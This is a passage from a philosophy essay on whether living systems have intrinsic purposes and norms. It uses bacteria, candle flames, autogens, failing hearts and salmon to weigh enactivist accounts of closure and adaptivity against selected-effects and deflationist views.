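However, a boundary can separate two things without either being directed at the other, as a coastline separates land from sea. To explain directedness, an enactivist can return to the molecule that fits the receptor but is useless to the cell. It attracts the bacterium as strongly as sugar does, but only sugar feeds the reactions that rebuild the receptors and flagella. The cell's metabolism therefore distinguishes sugar from the useless molecule even though its steering cannot, and no observer has to choose between them.

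A deflationist could apply the circle argument to production. Swimming brings the bacterium sugar, and sugar lets it power and rebuild its flagella, so the deflationist could ask why we should say that it swims in order to feed rather than that it feeds in order to swim. An enactivist can answer that a bacterium in a rich broth could stop swimming and live, whereas one that stopped feeding would eventually stop swimming. The circle of production is not symmetrical, so the comparison with a plain circle does not work here.

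But one process can depend on another in this way without having the other as its purpose. When a tree's leaves fall and rot, they feed the soil in which the tree grows. The tree would survive if somebody raked the leaves away one autumn, but there would be no leaves without the tree. This does not show that the leaves fall in order to feed the tree, and even a biologist who is happy to speak of purposes would want more evidence.

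Moreno and Barandiaran describe processes outside a cell as meaningful for it when they are "functional or disfunctional" for its maintenance. Like "good for the cell", this description either restates a fact about causes or needs a separate argument for the norm. Closure of production establishes a boundary and an order of dependence, but not an aim.

### Better and worse

Enactivists have come to accept part of this criticism. In 2004 Thompson took autopoiesis to be sufficient for the simplest kind of life. By 2011 he thought it was necessary but not sufficient, and that self-production alone could not ground purposes and norms. Chemists have built vesicles, tiny closed membranes that produce their own membrane material and can repair ruptures. Thompson cites these as part of his evidence. He counts them as minimally autopoietic, but they have no metabolism and cannot adapt their behaviour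 to their surroundings as bacteria do.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in a 2005 paper that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A system either produces itself or does not, and nothing in the definition makes one living state better than another. A well-fed bacterium and a half-starved one are both producing themselves, so by this standard alone they are doing equally well. This counts against Weber and Varela, who thought that self-production was enough to make things in an organism's surroundings attractive or repellent to it.

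Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limits of its survival and to change course before it reaches them. An adaptive system responds differently to survivable states depending on where they are leading. A bacterium tumbles when the sugar level starts to fall, even though it is not yet dying. Whether conditions are better or worse for the cell therefore affects what it does. The argument from self-production moved from what is good for a cell to what the cell aims at without this link.

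Adaptivity also helps with a challenge from Villalobos and Ward. They argue that neither a closed organization nor responding to some things and not others is enough for directedness. An enactivist who thinks the two are sufficient together has to explain why. The explanation could be that self-production gives the system something to lose, and adaptivity makes it sensitive to how close it is to losing it. A missile's guidance system tracks an aircraft, but the tracking does nothing to keep the guidance system in existence. The vesicle keeps itself in existence but tracks nothing. A bacterium's tracking helps to keep the bacterium in existence.

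Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but choose not to examine it, so they have not shown that this explanation fails. They deny only that a closed loop of sensing and moving, combined with selective responses, can justify the enactivist attitude to life, and they do not claim to have refuted that attitude. They even say it seems outlandish to deny that many complex organisms act in ways directed towards the world.

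The swimming bacterium may not be adaptive in the required sense. Thompson describes an adaptive system as one that monitors and regulates its own self-production, but the receptors in his example respond to sugar outside the cell, not to the state of its metabolism. A starving bacterium would keep swimming towards a useless molecule that triggered those receptors until it died. A cell that steered by its own energy supply would be a clearer case of adaptivity, because it would turn away once the supply began to fall. Sugar levels are normally a good guide to survival largely because bacteria whose receptors responded to useful molecules left more descendants. An enactivist who relies on this fact is appealing to evolutionary history, but the argument from self-production was supposed to need only the cell's present organization.

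A deflationist can describe either kind of cell as a mechanism. Sugar binds to a receptor, the receptor changes proteins inside the cell, and those proteins change how the flagella turn. A slower reaction adjusts the receptor's sensitivity, so the cell responds to changes in the sugar level and not just to the level itself. On this account, "nearing the limits of survival" means that some quantity is falling towards a value at which the cell's reactions stop, and the cell "registers" this in the sense that one chemical change reliably follows another.

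Enactivists can accept all of this description, because they hold that a cell has a norm simply by being organized in this way. No experiment on bacteria will settle whether they are right, since deflationists expect the same swimming and tumbling. But adaptivity makes the bacterium a harder case for deflationists than a guided missile or a drifting cell, because the bacterium responds to conditions that affect whether it survives. Enactivists who rely on adaptivity must also accept that self-production is not enough for purposes, so a vesicle that only makes and repairs its own membrane has none.

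## The candle flame that keeps itself burning

A candle flame helps to keep itself going, though it has no membrane and does not swim. Its heat melts the wax at the top of the candle. The liquid climbs the wick, much as water climbs a paper towel, and turns to vapour in the hot zone. The vapour burns and gives off the heat that melts and vaporizes more wax. Hot gas rises from the flame and carries off the waste, while fresh air moves in at the base and brings more oxygen.

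In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) quote a similar description by the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who concludes that a flame "exhibits self-maintenance". Bickhard adds that the current of air depends on gravity and a normal atmosphere, and the flame supplies neither. But a bacterium doesn't supply its own water or sugar, so dependence on outside conditions alone doesn't distinguish it from a flame.

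If a flame does everything that is supposed to give a bacterium purposes, then either flames have purposes too or the bacterium's purposes come from something else.

### The flame argument

Villalobos and Ward use the flame to test an enactivist claim about selective coupling. Two things are coupled when each keeps affecting the other, and the coupling is selective when only some of their features make a difference. For example, a bacterium responds to sucrose but not to most other molecules in the water. Enactivists hold that when a system with a closed organization is selective in this way, part of its surroundings comes to matter to it.

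A flame is selective too. Oxygen and nitrogen dioxide support its burning, and ammonia and carbon monoxide can serve as fuel, but nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide take no part. The properties of the candle and the air determine which gases the flame reacts with, and these reactions keep it alight. But this is no reason to say that the flame seeks or values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward conclude that selective coupling is not enough for purpose.

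They also give the examples of water in a mug, which absorbs material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag, and the fabric of a chair, which takes its shape from the sitter's weight but not from the colour of his hair. These examples show how common selective coupling is, but an enactivist can easily dismiss them because absorbing tea doesn't help keep the water in existence. The flame is a better example because its selective coupling keeps it burning.

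An enactivist may reply that a flame lacks the closed organization of a living thing. Villalobos and Ward are not sure that it lacks this, because the flame and the surrounding gases change each other. In any case, they ask why closure should matter. They have already argued that a closed loop of sensing and moving does not supply a purpose, and the flame shows that selective coupling does not supply one either. If closure and selective coupling are sufficient together, they say, enactivists must explain why.

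Conditions that are insufficient separately can be sufficient together. Neither wax vapour nor oxygen burns alone, but a hot mixture of the two does. A chemist can explain that the carbon and hydrogen in the wax combine with the oxygen, which releases energy. Enactivists need a comparable explanation of how closure and selective coupling together produce a purpose. Villalobos and Ward are right to ask for one, but that does not show that none exists.

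How much the flame example shows depends on whether a flame has closure. If a flame has both closure and selective coupling but no purposes, then the two together are not enough for purposes. If it lacks closure, the example shows only that selective coupling is not enough, which an enactivist can accept. Villalobos and Ward don't settle whether a flame has closure. They look for it in the exchange between the flame and the surrounding gases, whereas the argument from self-production is about whether a system makes the things that keep it going. Settling the question requires a stricter definition of closure.

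### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, offer such a definition. They start with a process that turns A into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on this process over a given period if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently with C than without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

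A slope is a constraint on a ball rolling down it, and an enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, which might otherwise take centuries. The reaction uses up its ingredients but leaves the enzyme as it was. The enzyme is a constraint only over the time the whole reaction takes, because it changes briefly when it binds to a molecule and eventually breaks down.

One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that builds or repairs the first. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making structures, build enzymes by following a sequence in messenger RNA. Making an enzyme does not use up the ribosome or the RNA, so both are constraints on that process, and the enzyme depends on them. Closure of constraints means that the constraints in a set depend on one another for their upkeep.

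Mossio and Bich explain the idea by comparing a cell with an engine, following the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Expanding gas does useful work only if something constrains it, such as a cylinder and a piston. People build these parts for an engine, whereas a cell uses some of the work from its energy supply to build and maintain the structures that make such work possible.

This definition excludes many natural cycles. In the water cycle, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes to form clouds and more rain. The biologist and philosopher Georg Toepfer counts this cycle as teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree because the constraints on the water do not depend on one another in a circle. The slope of the ground channels the river, for example, but the cycle does not produce that slope. A river does dig its bed, but the cycle would exist even if it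 did not.

The following table applies the definitions to a candle flame and a cell.

| System | What channels the flow | What it does | Does the system rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Wick | Draws liquid wax up to the hot zone | No, the flame gradually burns it away |
| Flame | Rim of solid wax | Holds the melted wax around the wick | No, the flame shapes the rim but makes no wax |
| Flame | Rising current of hot gas | Draws in oxygen and removes waste gases | Yes, for as long as the flame burns |
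| Cell | Enzymes | Speed up particular reactions | Yes, using ribosomes and messenger RNA |
| Cell | Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins | Yes, using proteins and RNA that the cell makes |
| Cell | Membrane | Keeps molecules together and limits what crosses | Yes, using lipids and proteins that the cell makes |

The wick and the wax come from a candle maker, and the flame destroys both. But the flame's heat keeps the rising current going. Air passes through the current quickly while its overall pattern stays much the same, so the current meets the two conditions for a constraint. The flame therefore maintains at least one of its constraints, whereas the cell maintains many that depend on one another. For instance, enzymes help to make the components of ribosomes, and ribosomes make enzymes.

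A flame does differ from a cell, but the difference is not quite that a cell has self-made constraints and a flame has none. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether flames, hurricanes and other patterns that last only while energy flows through them help to maintain their own conditions. Bickhard and others hold that they do. Other researchers say that external conditions determine the pattern, which then has no effect of its own on what maintains it.

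Mossio and Bich do not settle whether a flame constrains itself, but they accept that if it does, it is intrinsically teleological in a minimal way. It would maintain itself through a single large-scale constraint, the pattern as a whole, rather than through mutually dependent parts as a cell does. Villalobos and Ward's argument relies on the premise that flames have no purposes, so anyone who accepts minimal purposes in flames can reject the argument. But they would also have to give up the sharp contrast between living and nonliving things that made self-production look important.

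The flame's constraints are also harder to count than the table suggests. Heat from the burning zone drives the rising current, which brings oxygen to the burning zone. If the zone and the current are two constraints, one could argue that they maintain each other, and so even a flame has closure on a small scale. To resist this argument, Mossio and Bich need a reason to count them as one pattern, and that reason can't assume that a flame is too simple to have closure.

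A deflationist could similarly object that closure exists only in a biologist's description, because what counts as a constraint depends on the timescale the biologist chooses. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, points out that biologists may treat a red blood cell as a constraint when they study the reactions inside it, and as part of a process when they study circulation. But choosing a timescale does not determine what happens over that time. Whether an enzyme survives a reaction unchanged is a fact about the enzyme, even though a biologist chose to look at that reaction.

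Another complaint is that closure covers too much. The philosopher Justin Garson objects to organizational accounts of biological function with an imagined gas leak that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak helps itself persist, but preventing repairs is not its function. Montévil and Mossio's definition seems to exclude this case, because the escaping gas protects the hole without producing it. Garson's other example, panic disorder, is harder to exclude, because each attack makes the sufferer more nervous and another attack more likely, and the attacks occur in a body that has closure.

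Rider replies that Garson mistakes a general model for a definition. A model leaves things out, and Rider thinks we should judge this one by whether it helps researchers design more specific models and experiments. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for example, have used it to study how breast cells grown in a three-dimensional fibre matrix organize themselves into tissue. This is a good defence of closure as a research tool, but not of the further claim that closure gives cells purposes.

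### From closure to a goal

Mossio and Bich do make that further claim. They say a closed organization has effects that help maintain the conditions for its own existence, and that we can regard those conditions as its goal. They also treat these conditions as its norms, because the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

They deny that this requires the future to act on the past. Enzymes made earlier help make later ones, and each step follows ordinary chemistry. The circle appears when we describe how the kinds of parts in a cell depend on one another and leave out the order of events. This answers the worry that a goal would have to cause the events that come before it, but it does not yet show that the conditions the cell maintains are a goal.

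The structures in a cell help to maintain the organization they belong to. If a cell has a purpose at all, this closure is a good reason to say that the purpose belongs to the cell and not to a designer, but it doesn't show that the cell has one.

The argument about norms has the same difficulty as the step from "sugar prolongs the cell" to "sugar is good for the cell". The cell must take in energy or die, just as the flame must have oxygen or go out. Mossio and Bich have to explain how the cell's closure turns a condition for continuing into a standard the cell ought to meet. They show that the cell produces more of its own conditions than the flame does, but this is a difference in how the two continue.

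In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) argues that closure of constraints is too narrow a basis for purpose because it concentrates on self-production. He proposes to base purpose instead on regulatory control, the capacity of living things to control their internal processes and behaviour in ways that maintain them. A cell uses this capacity, and does more than replace its parts, when it switches to another food after one runs out.

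Regulation resembles Di Paolo's adaptivity, and it weakens the comparison with a flame. A flame that gets less oxygen burns less strongly, but it has no separate mechanism that responds to the shortage by changing how it burns. Regulation is therefore something active that cells do and flames do not. Deflationists can still describe both regulation and adaptivity as mechanisms.

### Chemistry that makes its own catalysts

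An autocatalytic set of molecules is a harder case than the flame. In a simple one, molecule A speeds up the production of molecule B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set makes the catalysts that channel its reactions, so it seems to have closure of constraints on a small scale.

In 2014 Mossio and Bich knew of no clear nonliving example of closure outside theoretical and computer models. They thought a real one would have to be complex enough to be at the edge of biology, and they were willing to call it intrinsically teleological. García-Valdecasas uses autocatalysis as his counterexample to autopoiesis and denies that autocatalysis has any purpose.

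Maturana and Varela denied that autocatalysis is autopoietic, because autocatalytic reactions do not determine their own spatial extent, which is set by a container they do not make. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion somewhat arbitrary. Varela's 1979 definition of closure requires that processes depend on one another, form a unity, and determine how the system can interact with its surroundings. It does not include a physical boundary. Varela later said that a definition of "living" should refer to the process and not to its materials, and García-Valdecasas suggests that the boundary may belong with the materials.

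The same organization could exist in different materials, but an autopoietic network has to mark itself off, whatever material it uses. Reactions in a flask don't do this, because the glass keeps the molecules together. The counterexample therefore works against Varela's looser definition of closure but not against the original definition of autopoiesis. García-Valdecasas could use a better example, the self-repairing vesicles that Thompson cites against his own earlier view that self-production is enough.

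García-Valdecasas claims that autocatalysis has no beneficiary, partly because the reactions make new molecules of A, B and C rather than preserving the original ones. He also thinks the set cannot benefit, because he regards it as an abstraction.

His other argument is about energy. Flames, whirlpools and autocatalytic reactions create order while energy or material flows through them. García-Valdecasas holds that such processes organize themselves in ways that use up the available supply as fast as possible. He calls this the principle of maximum entropy production. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work. A flame keeps burning by consuming its candle, so in his view its activity tends to put it out.

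The argument needs only the claim that the flame uses up its wax and does nothing to make it last, not the claim about maximum speed. But bacteria in a sealed dish can also eat all their sugar and starve, so using up a supply cannot show that something lacks purposes. A more promising difference is that some bacteria slow down or form resistant spores when food runs short. García-Valdecasas's own theory is meant to explain how a system could begin to limit its activity this way.

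### The autogen

The theory is Deacon's teleodynamics, and its simplest example is a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen. Deacon took the idea from viruses, whose protein shells assemble themselves, but an autogen would need neither a host cell nor DNA or RNA. It would work as follows:

1. A set of molecules speed up one another's production, using raw materials from their surroundings.
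2. These reactions also produce a molecule whose copies fit together to form a shell.
3. Shell molecules are most plentiful where the reactions are fastest, so shells tend to form there and enclose some of the catalysts.
4. A closed shell cuts the catalysts off from fresh raw materials. The reactions stop, and so does the production of shell molecules.
5. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, the reactions start again and produce new shells. If the catalysts have spread out, more than one complete autogen may form.

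Each process supports the other and also limits it. The shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart or continuing to use up their raw materials, and no new shell molecules would form without the catalysts. Together the two processes produce a stable package that can rebuild itself after damage. García-Valdecasas says that this relation between the processes is itself a constraint, in addition to the constraints within each of them. He identifies the whole that it preserves as an individual for whose benefit the processes work.

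A metal cap lowered over a candle puts out the flame and saves the remaining wax, but somebody has to make the cap and lower it. In an autogen, the reactions themselves make the equivalent of the cap, a shell. When the shell breaks, the reactions can start again on their own.

It is less clear that the autogen has the beneficiary that autocatalysis lacks. When a broken autogen forms two new ones, they contain newly made molecules, just as an autocatalytic set does. García-Valdecasas can reply that the pattern of constraints has survived, but a defender of autocatalysis can say the same about the pattern of an autocatalytic set. The shell makes a difference because it separates one autogen from another. Relying on the shell brings his view closer to that of Maturana and Varela, who excluded autocatalysis because it did not make its own container.

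Once an autogen's shell has closed and its reactions have stopped, it can remain inert until something breaks it. It does not detect that its shell is weakening or move towards raw materials, so it has nothing like the adaptivity that Di Paolo requires. The break that damages it also allows it to reproduce. If the shell breaks and two autogens form, it is hard to say whether this was good or bad for the first one.

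García-Valdecasas considers the objection that his account is circular because it assumes the benefit and norms it is meant to explain. He replies that self-repair and self-regulation require work to reduce departures from a target state. He defines this state as the physical arrangement in which the system keeps its tendencies to repair and regulate itself. On his account, the beneficiary is the individual that has this arrangement.

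This reply removes the word "benefit" from the definition, but "repair" and "target" still suggest that some states are better than others. In neutral terms, a broken autogen tends to form again, and the new one will tend to do the same if it breaks. This disposition is unusual, and it would distinguish an autogen from a flame even if nobody described either. García-Valdecasas still has to explain why returning to this state is a success for the autogen and not just what usually happens next.

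He also acknowledges that Deacon's original model did not treat biological individuality as central and left important parts of the theory implicit, including the higher constraint and the need for a beneficiary. Even if the chemistry works exactly as Deacon describes, that would not settle whether the autogen is an individual that can benefit.

### Explaining purpose or excluding flames

One could suspect that all these conditions exist only to exclude flames. A philosopher who is already convinced that bacteria have purposes and flames do not could pick any difference between them and call it the source of purpose. For example, bacteria contain proteins and flames do not, but nobody would accept that proteins create purposes merely because this gives the desired answer.

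Closure of constraints has more to recommend it than its fit with intuition. Mossio and Bich choose it because a closed system helps to determine the conditions under which it exists, and this bears on whether a purpose could be the system's own. They also accept results that a condition chosen only to match intuition would probably not produce. They concede that flames might have minimal purposes, and they have no objection in principle to saying that ecosystems have purposes if ecosystems turn out to have closure.

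García-Valdecasas asks how a process that uses up its supplies could become part of something that lasts, and the autogen's shell is a possible answer. Regulatory control explains why some organisms can cope with changes that would destroy a simpler system. But each proposal most directly explains persistence, and both sides already agree that cells persist.

An enactivist could answer that having a purpose might simply be having closure and regulation. Scientists found that lightning is an electrical discharge, not something extra that the discharge causes. If purpose is similar, there is nothing further to explain, and Villalobos and Ward are mistaken to demand an explanation of how the conditions produce it.

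But scientists had good reason to identify lightning with electrical discharge, since the discharge accounts for the flash, the thunder and the damage. To make a similar case, enactivists need to show that closure and regulation account for what people mean when they say that something has a purpose. An important part of what people mean is that things can go wrong. A flame can shrink or go out, but Mossio and Bich say that its parts have no functions, so none of them can malfunction. A living thing, by contrast, can survive for years with a part that works badly.

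## The heart that pumps badly

A healthy human heart pushes out more than half of the blood in its main pumping chamber with each beat. In one common kind of heart failure, it pushes out 40 percent or less. The patient gets breathless on the stairs and has swollen ankles, but may live for years. Most people would say that such a heart works badly, and that it would do so even if no doctor ever examined it.

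In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that a part has a function only if it could fail to perform it, since otherwise the word "function" would add nothing to a description of what the part does. In his example, a planet does nothing wrong when its regular orbit becomes unstable, but he thinks a heart can pump badly.

Anyone who derives norms from self-maintenance therefore has to say what a heart is supposed to do without appealing to what anybody wants from it. They also have to explain how a heart can fall short while it and its owner still exist.

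### Three conditions for having a function

The best-known attempt is by Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. They hold that a kind of trait has a function in a system if it meets three conditions:

1. Contribution: the trait helps to maintain the system's organization.
2. Production: that organization produces and maintains the trait.
3. Differentiation: the system makes several distinct structures, which help to maintain it in different ways.

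The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the cells, removes their waste and keeps the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body builds and repairs the heart, and it also makes lungs, kidneys and other organs that contribute in other ways. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function in this sense, because the body does not make it and so it fails the production condition. A flame fails the differentiation condition because all its chemical components combine to produce a single pattern.

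Mossio and colleagues want a heart's function to explain why the heart exists. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a part's function is an effect it produces, when the part is there because it produces that effect. Mossio and colleagues think closure makes it possible for a part to exist because of what it does. A woman's heart is there today partly because it pumped yesterday, which kept alive the body that repairs it.

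Hearts also make a noise. In someone who never sees a doctor, the noise does nothing to maintain the body, so it has no function. But Mossio and colleagues allow that where doctors listen to hearts and treat what they find, the noise may help keep patients alive, and so keep their hearts in existence. It would then have a secondary function. Pumping would remain the primary function because it belongs to the most basic way of staying alive that requires a heart. Similarly, they hold that a nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but that it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses.

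This surprising result makes the heart's functions depend partly on what doctors do. Mossio and colleagues can answer that the patient's survival is what counts, and that the doctors' aims are only among its causes.

### A weak heart that keeps its owner alive

Mossio and colleagues call a trait dysfunctional if it meets the production and differentiation conditions but does not contribute. For example, the body still makes and nourishes a blind eye, but the eye no longer turns light into signals, so its owner has to find other ways of getting about. Mossio and colleagues call each such way of staying alive a "regime of self-maintenance", and the eye is dysfunctional relative to the regime of sighted people.

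The failing heart is harder to classify. While the patient survives without a machine, his heart is pumping enough blood to keep him alive, so it does contribute. If it stops, he dies within minutes, and his body can no longer maintain the heart. So the definition, taken literally, hardly ever applies to hearts. Mossio and colleagues also speak of traits that perform their function inadequately, which better describes a weak heart, but their three conditions include no standard for how much pumping is adequate.

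Two later proposals try to supply this standard. Saborido and Moreno, in work with Mossio, appeal to regulation. As Barandiaran describes their account, a malfunctioning trait satisfies the norms for keeping the system in existence but breaks further norms that come from how the system regulates itself. A weak heart seems to fit this account. It keeps the patient alive at rest, but when he climbs the stairs, nerves and hormones stimulate it to pump more and it cannot. Barandiaran objects that the further norms are an unnecessary complication and that the account leaves out standard cases of malfunction.

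Barandiaran himself bases the standard on what the rest of the body needs to survive. The body must replace its sugar and move its blood at certain rates, and he calls the pattern of these requirements a "normative field". In his terms, a part is subfunctional if it pushes the body in the required direction but too slowly, as the weak heart does. A part is malfunctional if its effects do not tend in that direction, and nonfunctional if it has no effect at all.

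This comes much closer to a standard that no observer has chosen. A tortoise's slow heartbeat would kill a mouse, so whether a heart beats too slowly depends on the rest of the animal. A physiologist could measure how much blood the animal's brain and kidneys use and how quickly they would deteriorate with less. The shortfall in blood is a fact about the animal, but it is a failure only if the animal's survival is a standard for the heart to meet, rather than just a possible outcome.

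### A heart with no ancestors

Defenders of the main rival, the selected-effects account, find the norm in evolutionary history. They say a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that caused natural selection to favour the animals that had them. Those hearts pumped blood and made a noise, but only the pumping helped the animals survive and reproduce. According to Karen Neander, one of the account's main defenders, a part malfunctions when it cannot do what selection favoured it for. This easily explains why a weak or stopped heart is malfunctioning. Its function is still to pump blood, because nothing that happens to it now can change what earlier hearts did.

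Both accounts contain a loop like Wright's. In the selected-effects account the loop runs through many generations, while in the organizational account it can run through the life of one animal. The accounts therefore have different implications for traits with an unusual history. Philosophers often discuss the imaginary case of Swampman, an exact copy of a living human being that forms by chance from the molecules in a swamp when lightning strikes it.

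| Case | Selected-effects account | Organizational account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heart | Its function is to pump | Its function is to pump |
| Swampman's heart | It has no function, so it cannot malfunction | Its function is to pump, once the body is maintaining it |
| Organ that helped an animal's ancestors but now does nothing | It keeps its old function | It had a function but has lost it |
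| New trait that helps the first animal to have it | It has no function yet | It has a function if it meets the three conditions |

Mossio and colleagues complain that we learn nothing about the present organism from its organs' selected effects. Swampman's heart moves the same amount of blood as the heart it duplicates and keeps the same organs alive, and a cardiologist would treat the two alike. Defenders of selected effects reply that we can distinguish a heart's functions from its lucky benefits only by looking at its history, not at what it does now.

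Suppose Swampman's heart is weak from the start. The selected-effects account implies that nothing is wrong with it. The three conditions give little basis for calling it faulty either, because this heart has never pumped better and there are no other creatures of Swampman's kind to compare it with. On Barandiaran's version, the heart can still count as faulty, since Swampman's brain and kidneys need more blood than it supplies.

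Swampman does not exist, so intuitions about him are weak evidence. But the earliest self-producing systems on Earth did exist, and they presumably had little or no history of selection. Enactivists can attribute functions to the parts of these systems without such a history, while someone who relies only on selected effects must say that the parts had no functions at first. The selected-effects account does offer norms that do not depend on an observer, but these norms come from an organism's ancestors, so the account does not support the argument from self-production.

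### From lasting longer to being better off

Mossio and colleagues, and later Mossio and Bich, treat the conditions for a system's existence as its norms. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues used "closure" broadly enough to cover candle flames, so on this view flames have norms too. The differentiation condition explains only why the parts of a flame have no functions.

Peter McLaughlin, who published an earlier organizational account in 2001, tried to show that what keeps an organism going also benefits it. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, reconstructs his argument. McLaughlin starts from a thing's characteristic activity, which makes it the kind of thing it is. For a knife, that is cutting. Sharpening helps a knife cut but does not benefit the knife, which loses a little metal each time. An efficient detonator helps a torpedo explode, which destroys the torpedo.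 An organism's characteristic activity is to renew itself by renewing its parts, so an organism that does this well also continues to exist. McLaughlin concludes that whatever is good for an organism's self-renewal is good for the organism.

Holt thinks McLaughlin's argument is missing a premise. Circulation helps the body renew itself, and renewal preserves the body, but this shows that circulation is good for the body only if preservation is. Holt argues that McLaughlin assumes preservation is good for the body instead of deriving it from the facts about self-renewal. If the assumption holds for organisms, she adds, it seems to hold for flames and hurricanes as well.

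McLaughlin finds it hard to see how something could be good for an organism's repair without being good for the organism. This is persuasive for a heart patient, but his survival may seem good for him because he wants to live. The point is less obvious for an earthworm, which has several simple hearts but may not want anything. Saborido and Moreno state that the very fact of life implies norms that "instantiate objective values", which is the claim Holt thinks still needs an argument.

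García-Valdecasas agrees with McLaughlin that a function must benefit somebody, and complains that Mossio and his colleagues never say who benefits. He thinks they confuse two kinds of explanation. Hearts are necessary for distributing oxygen, but they are also necessary for heart attacks, which are not their function. Showing that one thing could not happen without another does not show that either is there for the sake of the other. In his view, distributing oxygen is a function because the organism benefits from it.

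The contribution condition already excludes heart attacks, though, because they do not help maintain the body. Defenders can also explain why maintenance should be the effect that counts. A heart's contribution to maintaining the body helps explain why the heart is still there, whereas its susceptibility to heart attacks does not. This answers the objection about explanation but does not show that anyone benefits.

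If there is a beneficiary, the obvious candidate is the body as a whole. García-Valdecasas quotes Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's conjecture that closure defines a biological individual. He replies that a set of mutually supporting constraints may not amount to one individual, and that something must hold the set together. He also reports that Moreno and Mossio reject terms such as "significance" as anthropomorphic. They could also avoid Holt's objection by claiming only that hearts help to maintain bodies. But then enactivists could not use their account to show that anything is good or bad for an organism.

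### Whose persistence sets the norm?

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water to spawn, and they usually die within weeks. A salmon that stayed at sea might well live longer, so if its own persistence sets the standard, spawning is very bad for it.

Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function within the individual organism. They suggest that successive generations form a larger self-maintaining system whose parts are individual organisms. In 2009 they admitted that nobody had worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno took up the proposal in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011). On their view, as Holt explains it, the semen of a grandfather, a father and a son can count as stages of a single trait, much as a person has the same heart at ten and at thirty. The trait helps to maintain the lineage,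 which keeps producing the trait.

This gives spawning a function, but it makes the lineage's persistence the standard. Maturana and Varela criticised Monod for subordinating the individual organism to a plan defined by its species, and a similar complaint applies here. An enactivist can consistently say that spawning is good for the lineage and bad for the salmon, but then one of the most elaborate things a salmon does goes against its own norm.

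The same problem arises inside the body. Holt describes how cells between a mammal embryo's developing fingers destroy themselves so that the fingers separate. Cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves too, which helps to prevent tumours. In an adult human, about ten billion cells die this way every day. An enzyme called caspase-3 carries out much of the destruction. It cuts a protein that had been blocking a second enzyme, which then breaks up the cell's DNA. Biologists say that caspase-3 has a function, but by performing it the enzyme brings about its own destruction, so its activity does not help to maintain it.

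Defenders of the organizational account could say that caspase-3 works for the body, but Holt sees three difficulties with this. First, Montévil and Mossio hold that only large groups of cells act as constraints on the whole body, so a single enzyme in a single cell is too small to count. Second, treating millions of these enzymes as one trait does not restore the loop, because they still destroy themselves. Third, if the body's persistence sets the norm for this enzyme, it is unclear why it should not set the norm for everything in the cell, which would leave the cell with no norms of its own.

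Holt recommends the philosopher Craig Delancey's 2006 proposal that a trait can have a function either by helping to keep itself in existence or by helping to bring about other traits of the same type. Caspase-3 does the second when it destroys a cell that would have become a tumour, because the body survives and makes more caspase-3. Holt acknowledges that such cases lack the loop of self-maintenance from which the organizational account derived its norms.

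A damaged cell that fails to destroy itself may go on living and dividing for a long time. It is doing well by the standard of its own persistence but badly by the standard of the body's. Both facts hold whether or not anyone observes them. But the cell and the body both maintain themselves, so self-maintenance cannot settle whether the cell ought to die. Even single-celled green algae sometimes destroy themselves, though they are not part of a body whose survival could set the norm. Holt reports that this can help neighbouring algae of the same strain and harm those of another.

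The selected-effects theory explains these cases more easily. Selection favoured salmon that spawned and animals whose damaged cells died, so spawning and programmed cell death have functions. But selection can favour a trait that kills the organism that has it, so a selected effect need not be good for that organism.

### Whether survival can account for all value

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett asks whether persistence could be the source of everything that matters to a living thing. He says that enactivist norms, in their defenders' most precise definition, are purely "proscriptive": they count against states in which the system could not survive, but do not rank the states in which it can. Suppose two women both live to ninety, but one has a weak heart and had to give up hill walking, which she loved. If persistence is the only standard, she is no worse off for having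 given it up. Barrett doubts that such a limited norm can "scale up" to explain creativity and enjoyment.

Adaptivity, the capacity to change course before reaching the limits of survival, does not remove this doubt. Barrett argues that an adaptive system, as Di Paolo defines it, aims only to restore its own viability, and that if it ends up better organized than before, this is a lucky accident. He also thinks the definition implies that nothing an organism does while it is safe counts as behaviour, which would exclude much of animal play.

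Di Paolo and his colleagues have proposed that one organism can contain several self-maintaining identities, which Barrett says enriches the view considerably. A habit of hill walking might be one such identity, since each walk makes the next more likely, and a weak heart would then threaten the habit as well as survival. But Barrett points out that each identity still has only the norm of persisting. Heavy smoking also sustains itself, and few people would conclude from this that each cigarette serves one of the smoker's own values.

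Enactivists could add norms that aim at something better than survival, but Barrett thinks such norms seem to conflict with the enactivist view that a living system is autonomous. Enactivists could also say that persistence explains only the simplest values, such as the value of sugar to a bacterium. Much of what makes a failing heart bad for a human being would then need another explanation.

### What observers expect or want

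A deflationist can say that a malfunction is a departure from what an observer expects or wants. Observers' expectations depend largely on what is typical. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds that a part is dysfunctional when it falls short of what is typical for animals of the same species, age and sex. He thinks this is an objective biological fact, but a deflationist could say that it only describes our expectations. Either way, typical performance is a poor standard. If an infection weakened every heart in a population, weak hearts would become typical, but the animals would still die early.

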